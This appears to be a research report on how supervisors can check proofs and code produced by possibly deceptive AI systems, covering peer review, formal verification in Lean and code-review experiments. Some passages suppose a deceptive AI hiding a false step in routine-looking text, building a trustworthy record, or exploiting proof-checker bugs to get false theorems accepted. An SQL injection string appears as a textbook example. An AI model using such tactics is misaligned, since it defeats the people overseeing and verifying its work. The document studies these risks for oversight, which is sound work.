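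Katz and Deligne, whose searches worked best, both went through the argument step by step while the author was available to explain it. When they did not understand a step, they could say so without having to prove it false, and the author then had to supply the missing reasoning or discover that he could not. Katz's experience at the lecture course suggests that the author's presence is not enough unless the reader insists on following every step.

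Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, and historians remember them because they are unusual. Mathematicians can also question an author and still disagree, as in the continuing dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture. Still, the comparison suggests that a supervisor should be able to question an AI system about any step, and should treat an unsatisfactory answer as a reason to withhold approval.

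### Whether later use would expose a misleading argument

Mathematicians reasonably defend this imperfect system on the grounds that important results get further scrutiny when others use them and that most flawed proofs can be repaired. D'Alessandro gives the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces. Several teams worked through Perelman's papers and found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but his own methods could fix them all. Andersen concluded from her interviews that published proofs often contain minor errors but rarely irreparable ones.

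Scrutiny through use failed to expose the error in Voevodsky's lemma because the lemma's applications were true anyway. It also stops when people begin to doubt a theorem and avoid it, as they did with Kapranov and Voevodsky's. Even when it succeeds, it can take years, which is too long for someone who must decide this week whether to run a program based on an argument that it is safe.

The claim that most flawed proofs have true conclusions depends on how mathematicians choose what to prove. They usually work on statements they have good reason to believe, and they try to get the proof right. A deceptive system would start from a false conclusion and build an argument for it, which no repair could make sound.

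Suppose referees reject one in three papers with false conclusions and accept every paper with a true one. If 5 percent of submissions have false conclusions, about 3.4 percent of accepted papers will too. If half of submissions have false conclusions, 40 percent of accepted papers will, even though the referees are equally skilled. The reliability of published mathematics is therefore partly due to its authors, and a supervisor cannot assume that referees alone would ensure it.

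A deceptive author could exploit the habits that save referees time by putting the false step in a routine-looking passage and building a good record on easier problems. None of Greiffenhagen's interviewees suggested that authors leave gaps on purpose in the hope of getting away with them. Referees have therefore had little practice at catching deliberate deception. Katz's method would also work less well against such an author, because it depended partly on Wiles's willingness to admit that he had no answer.

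A supervisor may be able to expose a false conclusion with a consistency check. Simpson was in much the same position as an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, and outsiders had two conflicting papers with no obvious way to choose between them. They could have made progress by checking Simpson's counterexample, which was more explicit than the proof it refuted. The flawed step was not identified until 2020, so a supervisor who insisted on seeing it before rejecting the proof would have had to wait until then.

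## Errors found when proofs are rewritten for a computer

Formalising a proof means rewriting it for a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or HOL Light, which accepts no step without a justification. Referees can accept a step because it seems plausible, so the errors that formalisation uncovers give some idea of what earlier readers missed.

### How a proof assistant checks a step

The user of a proof assistant writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts a theorem only if it follows from the axioms and earlier theorems by a fixed list of rules. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, describe HOL Light's kernel as a few hundred lines of code, with ten rules and three axioms. The rest of the program can use any method to search for proofs, because the kernel still checks whatever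 it finds.

Most of the work lies in writing the proof out in full. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) explain in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* that the formaliser expands the text before transcribing it into code, filling in the steps a mathematician would call obvious and the arguments the author left to the reader.

In Lean, the false proof that two equals one would fail at line 5, because cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero, and a − b is zero when a equals b. The student argument called "the gap" would also fail, at the step from n · n = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n, until somebody cited the theorem about primes. The first step is false and the second is only unfinished, but in both cases the user sees only that Lean has not accepted the proof.

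*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that left out a condition at the end of a long textbook definition. When the agent tried to prove a later theorem, it repeatedly failed at the cases that needed this condition, and it could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A proof assistant can therefore show where an argument is stuck, but somebody still has to work out why.

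### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A computer-checked proof guarantees only the theorem as the code states it, which may not be the one the author meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, has had 291 formal statements corrected because they did not match the intended problem. About 83 percent of the errors arose in the translation rather than in the original text. Some errors are tiny, such as one mentioned in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), where a problem's formal version required m, rather than n, to be nonzero.

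A statement in familiar terms is easier to check. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 percent. In the formal version, the balls have radius 1. For every packing there must be a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains the centres of at most πr³/√18 + cr² balls. Dividing by r³ converts this to a limit on density, and the second term vanishes as r grows, leaving π/√18, or about 0.74. A mathematician can check in a few minutes that this matches the conjecture, without reading the proof.

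A correct formal proof also does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, as x = 0 shows. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof that did not contain the original error.

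Bastounis and his colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean version needs five. They do not say that the paper's lemma is false. The Lean proof establishes the main theorem either way, but it does not verify the stronger lemma for mathematicians who want to use it elsewhere.

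They also proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result covers arbitrary texts, but an author can still settle what a particular theorem means. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading.

### Whether the checker is sound

The checker can also contain bugs. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, found one in Lean's kernel. A malicious program running in the same process could use it to get a false theorem accepted. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the fix, such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

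Another bug was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses it to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. For one operation on text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string while the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Treating both results as correct produces a contradiction, from which anything follows. The trick was detectable because Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler.

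An AI system that searches for any way to get a proof accepted might exploit either bug, though an honest mathematician is unlikely to do so by accident. A supervisor can reduce this risk by inspecting the list of axioms and running the proof through several independently written checkers, since a trick that works on one is unlikely to work on all of them.

### The Kepler conjecture

Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998 with a long written argument and extensive computation. Hales's programs came to more than 50,000 lines, and Ferguson's to 137,000. The referees worked mostly in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. They checked many specific assertions, found them "essentially correct in every case", and became strongly convinced that the approach was right. But they could not certify the whole proof, which included many inequalities with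 little structure to guide a reader. The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification.

Hales's published proof of the Kepler conjecture had one significant gap. For an argument called the main estimate, he had assumed that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons, whose boundaries do not cross or touch themselves, but his justification did not cover every case. His team found the gap while writing the blueprint for the formalisation, a more detailed version of the proof. The new argument that filled it took about thirteen pages. This is apparently the error in the main estimate that Hales and colleagues later called the most significant one they found.

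The referees found every assertion they tested to be essentially correct, but the proof still had a substantial gap. Checking a sample of steps is likely to miss an error when very few steps are bad. People found the gap while writing out the details, not by running a computer check.

Hales announced the formalisation project, Flyspeck, in 2003, and in 2009 he and colleagues estimated that it might take about twenty years of one person's work. The last large calculations ran in the summer of 2014. During the project, the team corrected hundreds of small errors and found a bug in a program that listed the possible counterexamples to the conjecture. The original calculation had never run the faulty code, so its list was complete, but the bug made an early draft of the blueprint miss two cases.

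The Kepler conjecture is now beyond reasonable doubt, but Hales and his colleagues do not claim to have listed every error in the 1998 proof. They formalised a later proof, the blueprint, which divides space differently and replaces many of the original arguments, so nobody has a complete count of the flaws in the version the referees read.

### True theorems with faulty proofs

Other projects have found faulty proofs of theorems that still held. In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old proof underlying a widely used branch of mathematics while translating material needed for Fermat's last theorem. Mathematicians quickly fixed it, according to a summary of New Scientist's report that Wheeler passed on to a mailing list on formal proof. The quick repair makes the error less serious than its age and position suggest. Much later work depended on the result, but apparently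 none of it had to change.

Other repairs were harder. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) reports that Sébastien Gouëzel found an error when he tried to formalise a theorem by Vladimir Shchur, and that fixing it took a nontrivial argument. The theorem describes how closely nearly shortest paths follow shortest ones in certain curved spaces. In an exchange with Paulson and colleagues on a mailing list for the proof assistant Isabelle, Manuel Eberl pointed to another case with no easy repair. The eventual solution was to prove a stronger statement, with a much more complicated proof.

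The formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions is a milder case, with no comparable trouble on record. The project began in March 2024 (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). The start-up Math, Inc. later completed both proofs with its AI system, Gauss. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that the company's systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers.

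### A false theorem about the Higgs potential

A 2006 theoretical physics paper had a worse problem, because its main theorem on stability was false. Markos Maniatis and three colleagues had studied the two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the standard theory of particles that adds a second Higgs field. The potential of these fields, a kind of energy, is stable if it cannot fall below some fixed level. The paper gave a simple test for this, and physicists used it as a standard reference for twenty years. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, showed that an unstable potential can pass the test.

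One can describe the two fields by a size K, which is positive unless both fields vanish, and a direction k, which is a vector of length at most 1. The potential is then

V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)

where J₂ and J₄ are numbers that depend only on the direction. If J₄ is positive, the second term wins for large K, so the potential has a lowest value in that direction. If J₄ is zero, the potential stays bounded as long as J₂ is not negative. The paper's test was that every direction must satisfy one of these two conditions.

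Passing the test guarantees that the potential has a lowest value in each direction, but there are infinitely many directions, and their lowest values may have no lower bound. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are the first two components of k. In the direction where k₁ = 1, the other components must be zero, so J₂ and J₄ are zero, and so is the potential. J₄ is positive in every other direction, so all directions pass.

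For a direction of length 1 with k₂ negative and the third component zero, the lowest value of V is −J₂²/(4J₄), which equals −(1 + k₁)/(4(1 − k₁)). This is −4.75 for k₁ = 0.9, −49.75 for 0.99, and −499.75 for 0.999. The lowest value falls without limit as k₁ approaches 1, although the potential is zero at k₁ = 1. A correct test has to require a single lower bound that holds for all directions.

Tooby-Smith thinks many readers would naively assume this potential is stable. A physicist sent straight to the faulty step might therefore have approved it, since everything it implies about a single direction is true. Formalisation exposed the error because proving the test sufficient required giving an explicit lower limit that holds for all directions, and none exists.

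The error probably does little practical harm. It affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the part of the potential that J₄ describes, where the paper's conclusions hold. This may also explain why the error lasted so long, as with Voevodsky's lemma, whose applications needed only a weaker version.

### How common serious errors are

Eberl wrote that formalising any non-trivial proof will probably uncover a mistake, gap or missing case, which he called a slight exaggeration at most. Most of these errors are easy to fix, and he thinks people usually do not publish them. When he wrote politely to authors about less trivial ones, he got a reply about half the time.

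These cases can't be used to calculate a comparable rate for serious errors, because an overturned theorem merits a paper, while a formaliser who fixes twenty slips may mention none of them. *Formal Conjectures* sorts its 291 errors by cause, but these are errors in formal statements, most of them introduced during translation. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a project aimed at the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, separates mistakes in published theorems and definitions from mistakes in proofs. That distinction would help in counting flawed steps, but the project's system usually corrects a faulty proof while writing the formal one, so the count depends on how carefully it records its repairs.

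The choice of proofs also makes serious errors look rarer than they are. Formalisers tend to pick famous theorems that many experts have already studied. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) says the sphere-packing formalisation was "close to worthless" on its own because nobody doubted the result. Formalisers also often work from a later account that reflects years of human correction. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) follows a 2007 book by John Morgan and Gang Tian, not the papers by Perelman in which several teams had found gaps.

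*From Trust to Verification*, published by the Simons Foundation, reports that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a complicated new proof of his, and that it held up. Tooby-Smith, by contrast, picked the Higgs paper because he expected it to be easy and correct. It was among the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalise, and he suggests that there may be many more such errors. That is possible, but one failure is too little evidence to estimate a rate. Even with one failure in five randomly chosen papers, the true rate could be anywhere between about half a percent and 72 percent.

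The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that referees and later readers routinely miss small errors, occasionally miss a broken proof, and at least once accepted a false theorem for twenty years. They are much better at judging whether a result is true than at checking every step of its proof.

### How AI has changed the cost

Until recently, formalisation was too slow for routine checking. A team had spent about two years formalising Viazovska's eight-dimensional sphere-packing proof when Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., finished it. For the 24-dimensional proof, Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the paper, and Gauss produced about 120,000 lines of Lean.

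In August 2026 a team of Claude agents at Anthropic formalised Fermat's last theorem in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. People contributed only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments on priorities. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog post published in September, the achievement had "hardly caused a stir".

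In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, AI agents made mistakes of the kind that referees look for. One agent marked a lemma as a few days' work, but another noticed that the lemma's proof relied on a deep theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which was expected to take months. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and this caught several false statements early. Proofs of the remaining statements had to pass Lean's kernel. The final proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two external programs also accepted it.

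The proof follows a simplified account of Wiles's argument, written after he repaired it, so the run did not test his 1993 manuscript. A formalisation of that manuscript would have stopped at or before the construction that Katz asked about. It is unclear whether an AI system would then have reported the gap or found a way around it.

Writing several million lines of code no longer takes decades, but the computation required and gaps in Lean still limit what people can formalise. The Fermat run produced about six billion tokens, the word pieces that language models write in, and Math, Inc. says that Lean still lacks the basic material for many areas of mathematics.

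### When nobody has to find the flawed step

In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (Xena Project), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes how formalization changes the reader's task. In July 2026 a colleague sent him a twelve-page AI-written counterexample to a question that Alexander Grothendieck had left open about 60 years earlier. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. In less than five minutes, he checked that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it claimed what it was supposed to, and that the 1,076 lines compiled. His refusal was sensible, because he had recently read an AI-written exposition without noticing a false claim in it.

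The same approach has been applied to a more famous question, the invariant subspace problem. In finite dimensions, every linear map on a complex space sends some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, with a closed subspace in place of the line. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that it does, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew it. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper by Claude, with a Lean version, proving that it does not.

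The Spanish blog post *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) notes that no machine checks whether the theorem in the paper is the same as the one in Lean. Anthropic itself lists some differences, which concern the proof more than the result. For example, the two versions construct the counterexample as a limit in different senses, and one estimate in the Lean version has an extra factor of two.

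Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an outside check, traced every term in the formal theorem back to its definition and confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians had known counterexamples in more general spaces since the 1980s. The audit also ran the proof through three checkers. As a test, it deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes the theorem false, and confirmed that the proof no longer compiled.

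Two papers from 2023 had argued that every such map does have an invariant subspace. A computer-checked proof to the contrary shows that each contains an error, without anyone having to locate it. Simpson's counterexample had also contradicted Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper, but neither proof had been checked by computer, so readers had to judge which one was wrong.

A supervisor who has a computer-checked proof doesn't need to search for a flawed step, provided the formal statement captures what they want to know and the checkers are sound. This holds even if the author is dishonest, because the kernel rejects an argument with a missing step, however obfuscated the argument is. *LeanMarathon* (2026) argues that a formal version should be the guarantee of correctness for AI-discovered proofs in particular. The supervisor still has to read the statement and its definitions, but this usually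 takes much less time than checking the proof.

This works less well for programs. Engineers have formally verified real software, including a C compiler, CompCert, and the core of an operating system, seL4. But somebody must first write down precisely what the program should do. Most projects have no such specification, and a requirement such as "safe to run" is hard to state precisely. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out.

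Most other arguments also depend on facts that no proof assistant can check. Tooby-Smith's code marks the definition of the Higgs potential as an input, and Lean can verify what follows from it but not whether nature has two Higgs doublets. A formal version of the medical papers with planted errors would have taken the biased method of assigning patients as a premise. A formal proof in the debate about a software library would similarly have to assume which version the program uses.

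## Experiments on finding flaws in code

Most programs have no precise specification, so someone has to read the code to judge whether it does what it should. In code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Researchers can plant a flaw in such a change and see whether reviewers comment on the right line and explain the problem. This is a more direct test of how well people locate flaws than asking them whether a proof is valid.

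*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation, reports one of the earlier experiments. The researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known flaws of three common kinds, and none of the developers found all seven. They were not very effective overall, and their results varied widely, but neither experience nor education predicted who did well.

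Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some may have found more real flaws just because they were more willing to object. Ranking reviewers by the number of real flaws they found would partly reward that willingness.

In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), general experience also failed to predict how well 15 professional engineers did security-related programming with AI assistants, although a group that small could hide a moderate effect. Familiarity with the code seems to matter more, so an expert for this purpose may need to be someone who knows the particular program. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, reports that expertise in the relevant part of a program is a good indicator of review quality. Its evidence comes from projects such as the Linux kernel and companies such as Microsoft.

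### A flaw with no visible attack

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each participant received one of two versions, both about 140 lines long, in which the program used a value from the user without checking it first. The code shown was enough to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it.

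In one version, the program looks up an employee by inserting an ID between quotation marks in a database query. An attacker can enter `' or '1'='1` in place of an ID. This closes the quotation and adds a condition that is always true, so the query matches every employee. This attack, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example.

In the other version, the program calculates the price of extra holiday by multiplying the number of days by a rate. It accepts negative numbers, so an employee who "buys" minus five days receives money instead of paying.

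In the first review, 52 of 80 participants (65 percent) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21 percent) found the missing check on the number of days. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without giving its type or location, and invited those who had not found it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the missing check. After both reviews, 15 of 80 had still missed the SQL injection and 45 of 66 had still missed the missing check.

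The two flaws have the same cause, but SQL injection is easier to recognise. A reviewer who sees a program paste a user's text into a query can remember the attack instead of inventing it. The line that calculates the holiday price looks correct and gives the right answer for every ordinary input. A reviewer notices the missing check only by imagining a negative number and working out who would then pay whom. A missing case in a proof is hard to spot for the same reason.

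In the second review, participants knew that the code had a security flaw but not where it was, much like an honest debater who knows that an argument is flawed but not where. This knowledge helped only 7 of the 52 people who had not already noticed the missing check to find it. Eight of those who missed it said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the security flaw. People who expect one flaw may stop looking once they find something wrong.

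The experiment had no group that read the code twice without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The participants were also volunteers with little at stake. But the code was short, and two thirds of the people whose code contained the less obvious flaw never found it.

### Instructions and checklists

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether better instructions would help reviewers find security flaws. They gave 150 participants a 160-line code change that registered users for a web service and contained two such flaws. The code could write a new user's private data to an error log, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

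The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They gave the first no special instructions and told the other three to look for security problems. Two of these three groups also had to work through a checklist item by item. One checklist had 22 general questions, some of them irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven questions chosen to fit the code. Both included questions that could lead a reviewer to the two flaws.

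| Group | Found the private data in the log | Found the outdated password method |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Security instruction and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Security instruction and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Across both flaws, participants without special instructions found 12 percent of the flaws they could have found, and those with instructions found 54 percent. The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues report is in the odds of finding a flaw. The detection rate was about 4.5 times as high.

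Many developers apparently can find such flaws but don't look for them. The only person who noticed the log unprompted worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about logging card numbers. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) reports a survey of 182 developers, only 9 of whom mentioned security when asked what they look for in a review. When asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it.

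The checklists added little or nothing, even though they pointed towards the flaws. A question about outdated encryption helps only reviewers who know that MD5 is outdated, and participants who missed this flaw often said they lacked the knowledge to find it. With about 40 people in each group, however, the experiment could easily have failed to detect an improvement of 20 percentage points. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws before reading the checklist. Two people are too few to estimate a rate, but specialists may do much better than the participants in the table.

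Older experiments also gave mixed results. Software teams once inspected code in formal meetings, following a procedure Fagan described in 1976, and researchers often tested checklists in that setting. In one experiment, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, but several other experiments showed no significant difference.

A supervisor who knows what kind of flaw is likely can easily tell reviewers to look for it, but doing so may narrow their attention. In the holiday experiment, 70 of the 146 participants missed the ordinary bug in the first review, and none of those 70 reported it when they looked again for a security flaw. Some may have seen it and thought it irrelevant to the new task. A supervisor who doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect would need several reviews with different instructions.

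### Position and length

Reviewers may also miss a flaw because of where it is. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 participants reviewed a change of five files, each about 50 lines long. The researchers planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped them for about half of the participants.

One bug gave customers at level 2 no discount. According to a comment in the code, customers at levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the program tested whether the level was greater than 2. When this bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 participants (61 percent) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) when it was in the last file.

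The other bug was a missing "break", the instruction that stops a program from running on into the next case. Without it, the program doubled the shipping cost for British addresses. 26 of 50 participants found this bug when it was in the first file and 24 of 56 when it was in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is unclear why position mattered more for the discount bug. Reviewers can spot a missing "break" by comparing neighbouring lines that otherwise follow the same pattern, but to find the discount bug they must check the code against its description, and fading attention may affect that task more.

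Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Nearly three quarters thought the position of the discount bug had not affected them. But position accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in who found the bug, so other differences between reviewers matter far more. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 proposed changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that later files received fewer comments. Those records can't show how many flaws the reviewers missed, but they suggest that file order affects real reviews too.

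Reviewers must hold more in memory to find flaws that involve several places in the code. In an experiment by Baum and colleagues, cited by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers with a larger working memory, which holds information during a task, were better at finding such flaws. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other kinds of flaws.

According to *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook, reviewers become much less effective when a change exceeds 200 to 400 lines, or after 60 to 90 minutes. This advice is based largely on records of real reviews, in which nobody knew how many defects the code contained. For example, the textbook cites a study of 212,687 changes in which 66 to 75 percent of the detected defects were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. This figure alone doesn't show that reviewers miss more in longer changes, because it also depends on how much code was in changes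 of each size. A better test would be to hide the same flaw in a short change and a long one.

### Reviewing with AI help

AI tools could compensate for some of these weaknesses, since they don't get tired during a long review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in AI-written code. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, reviewed the code. The reviewers spent about 50 minutes on a typical example, but AI critics based on GPT-4 caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The contractors who planted the bugs had been asked to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have put the critics at a disadvantage.

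Contractors who started from an AI critic's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did by itself. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so they helped more by removing imaginary bugs than by finding real ones the critic had missed.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of short programs containing planted problems. Some of the developers' reviews started from a review by GPT-4, but the median reviewer found half of the planted problems with or without this help. Many of these problems concerned documentation or the organisation of the code, so this is not a detection rate for flaws that make a program fail.

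GPT-4's own reviews covered 42 percent of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews kept most of the comments, added few of the planted problems GPT-4 had missed, and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. They commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone. The assisted developers reported more problems overall, but the additional ones were mostly minor. GPT-4 missed a serious bug in a program that was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8.

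In a third condition, the researchers gave the developers reviews that correctly identified every planted problem and said an AI had written them. The developers usually kept all the comments but saved no time, because they still had to understand each one and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people an AI review only after they have finished their own, so that it doesn't restrict where they look.

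Every comment in that condition was correct, so it could not show whether developers would reject a false one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) gives some evidence from an experiment in which 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true when a piece of code runs. The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

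Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit in that experiment. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), a study of 34 participants, suggests that detailed explanations may lead developers to question an AI reviewer more often, which is useful only if the comments they question are wrong.

Developers seem more cautious when they believe an AI wrote the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, showed 32 practitioners human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-written. The participants looked at code with the label for longer than at the same code without it, by up to 60 percent for the more complex parts, but their eye movements showed no sign of closer reading. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra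 time helped.

Two reports from companies are also of limited use here because neither shows how many flaws the developers missed. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred reviews led by an AI. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 proposed changes. Developers in that study acted on many AI comments, but other comments were faulty or irrelevant, and changes took longer to complete.

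The experiments by McAleese and Tufano used models based on GPT-4, and current models are much stronger. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a test in which AI reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of 47 defects planted in scientific code and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects and named the planted defect in its stated reason in 44 of 46 cases, so it was good at locating defects as well as detecting them. It also had the most false alarms, and if one change in 100 were defective, only about one in 60 of its rejections would be justified.

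AI reviewers can also send people to the wrong line. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests of five functions each, in which an AI reviewer handled textbook bugs well but did not reliably find bugs that required knowledge of what the program was for. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five runs, the reviewer flagged an assumption about sorting and said the rest was correct. A developer who checked only that assumption would have missed the real flaw.

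### How a large codebase differs

Researchers keep these tasks small so that participants can finish them, and they remove many of the difficulties of real programs. In the file-position experiment, the researchers avoided links between the two files that contained bugs. Khojah and colleagues removed lines that depended on other files, and Tufano and colleagues chose programs that required no specialist knowledge. By contrast, the real vulnerabilities that Risse and his colleagues confirmed all depended on code outside the function. In Braz and Bacchelli's survey, developers also reported difficulty with outside libraries and interactions between distant parts of a program.

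A large codebase also contains far more sound code per flaw. The programs in Tufano's experiment averaged about 250 lines, and a typical review took somewhat more than half an hour. At that pace, one person would need more than 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to read a million lines once. By the end, the reviewer would have to remember code read months earlier to notice a conflict with it.

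Real reviewers have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They may know the program well, can run it and ask its author questions, and have to live with the consequences of a mistake. These advantages help most with a small change to familiar code, and much less when an AI system delivers a large program that nobody on the team has read.

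## Flaws that passed code review and paid audits

Some software projects publish their reviewers' comments, so researchers can also study reviews of real changes. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and Chromium OS, a related operating system, require a review of every change. When someone later reports a security flaw, researchers can trace it to the change that introduced it and read the reviewers' comments on that change.

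### Caught and missed flaws in Chromium

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, ran a case-control study, a design medical researchers use for rare diseases. Medical researchers compare the histories of people who have the disease with those of people who don't, rather than following a large population to see who falls ill. Paul and colleagues collected 516 Chromium OS reviews in which someone had caught a security flaw and 374 in which reviewers had missed one.

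To find flaws that reviewers had caught, the researchers searched the comments on about 405,000 reviews for 105 terms such as "overflow", "race" and "exploit", and read the promising ones. They counted a flaw as caught only if the code supported the reviewer's concern and the developer who wrote the change acknowledged it or fixed the code. To find flaws that reviewers had missed, they took 239 security flaws that developers had repaired later and traced the repaired lines back to the 374 changes that had introduced them.

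The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Kind of flaw | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts that run at the same time | 182 | 23 |
| Missing or faulty check on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

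Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws visible in a few lines and to miss those that require running the program or understanding a larger part of it. For example, the C function strcpy copies text without checking whether it fits, so a reviewer can object on seeing its name. But a reviewer has to know the order in which distant parts of a program run to see that it uses memory after releasing it.

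The search terms probably exaggerate some of these differences. They included "strcpy" and "race" but not "validate", so the search could easily overlook a reviewer who caught a missing input check by asking whether a number could be negative. A dangerous call that escaped review might also be recorded as the memory error it later caused. But the terms included "dangling", the usual word for a reference to released memory, so they are less likely to explain the gap in the last row, where reviewers caught 3 flaws and 62 escaped.

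The researchers also fitted a statistical model to see which features of a review predicted whether it would catch the flaw. The strongest predictor was the number of directories (folders of code) that a change affected, with reviewers more likely to miss the flaw as that number rose. The odds of catching a flaw were 4.55 times as high if the change was a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers pay more attention to code that has already gone wrong. Longer reviews were also more likely to catch the flaw.

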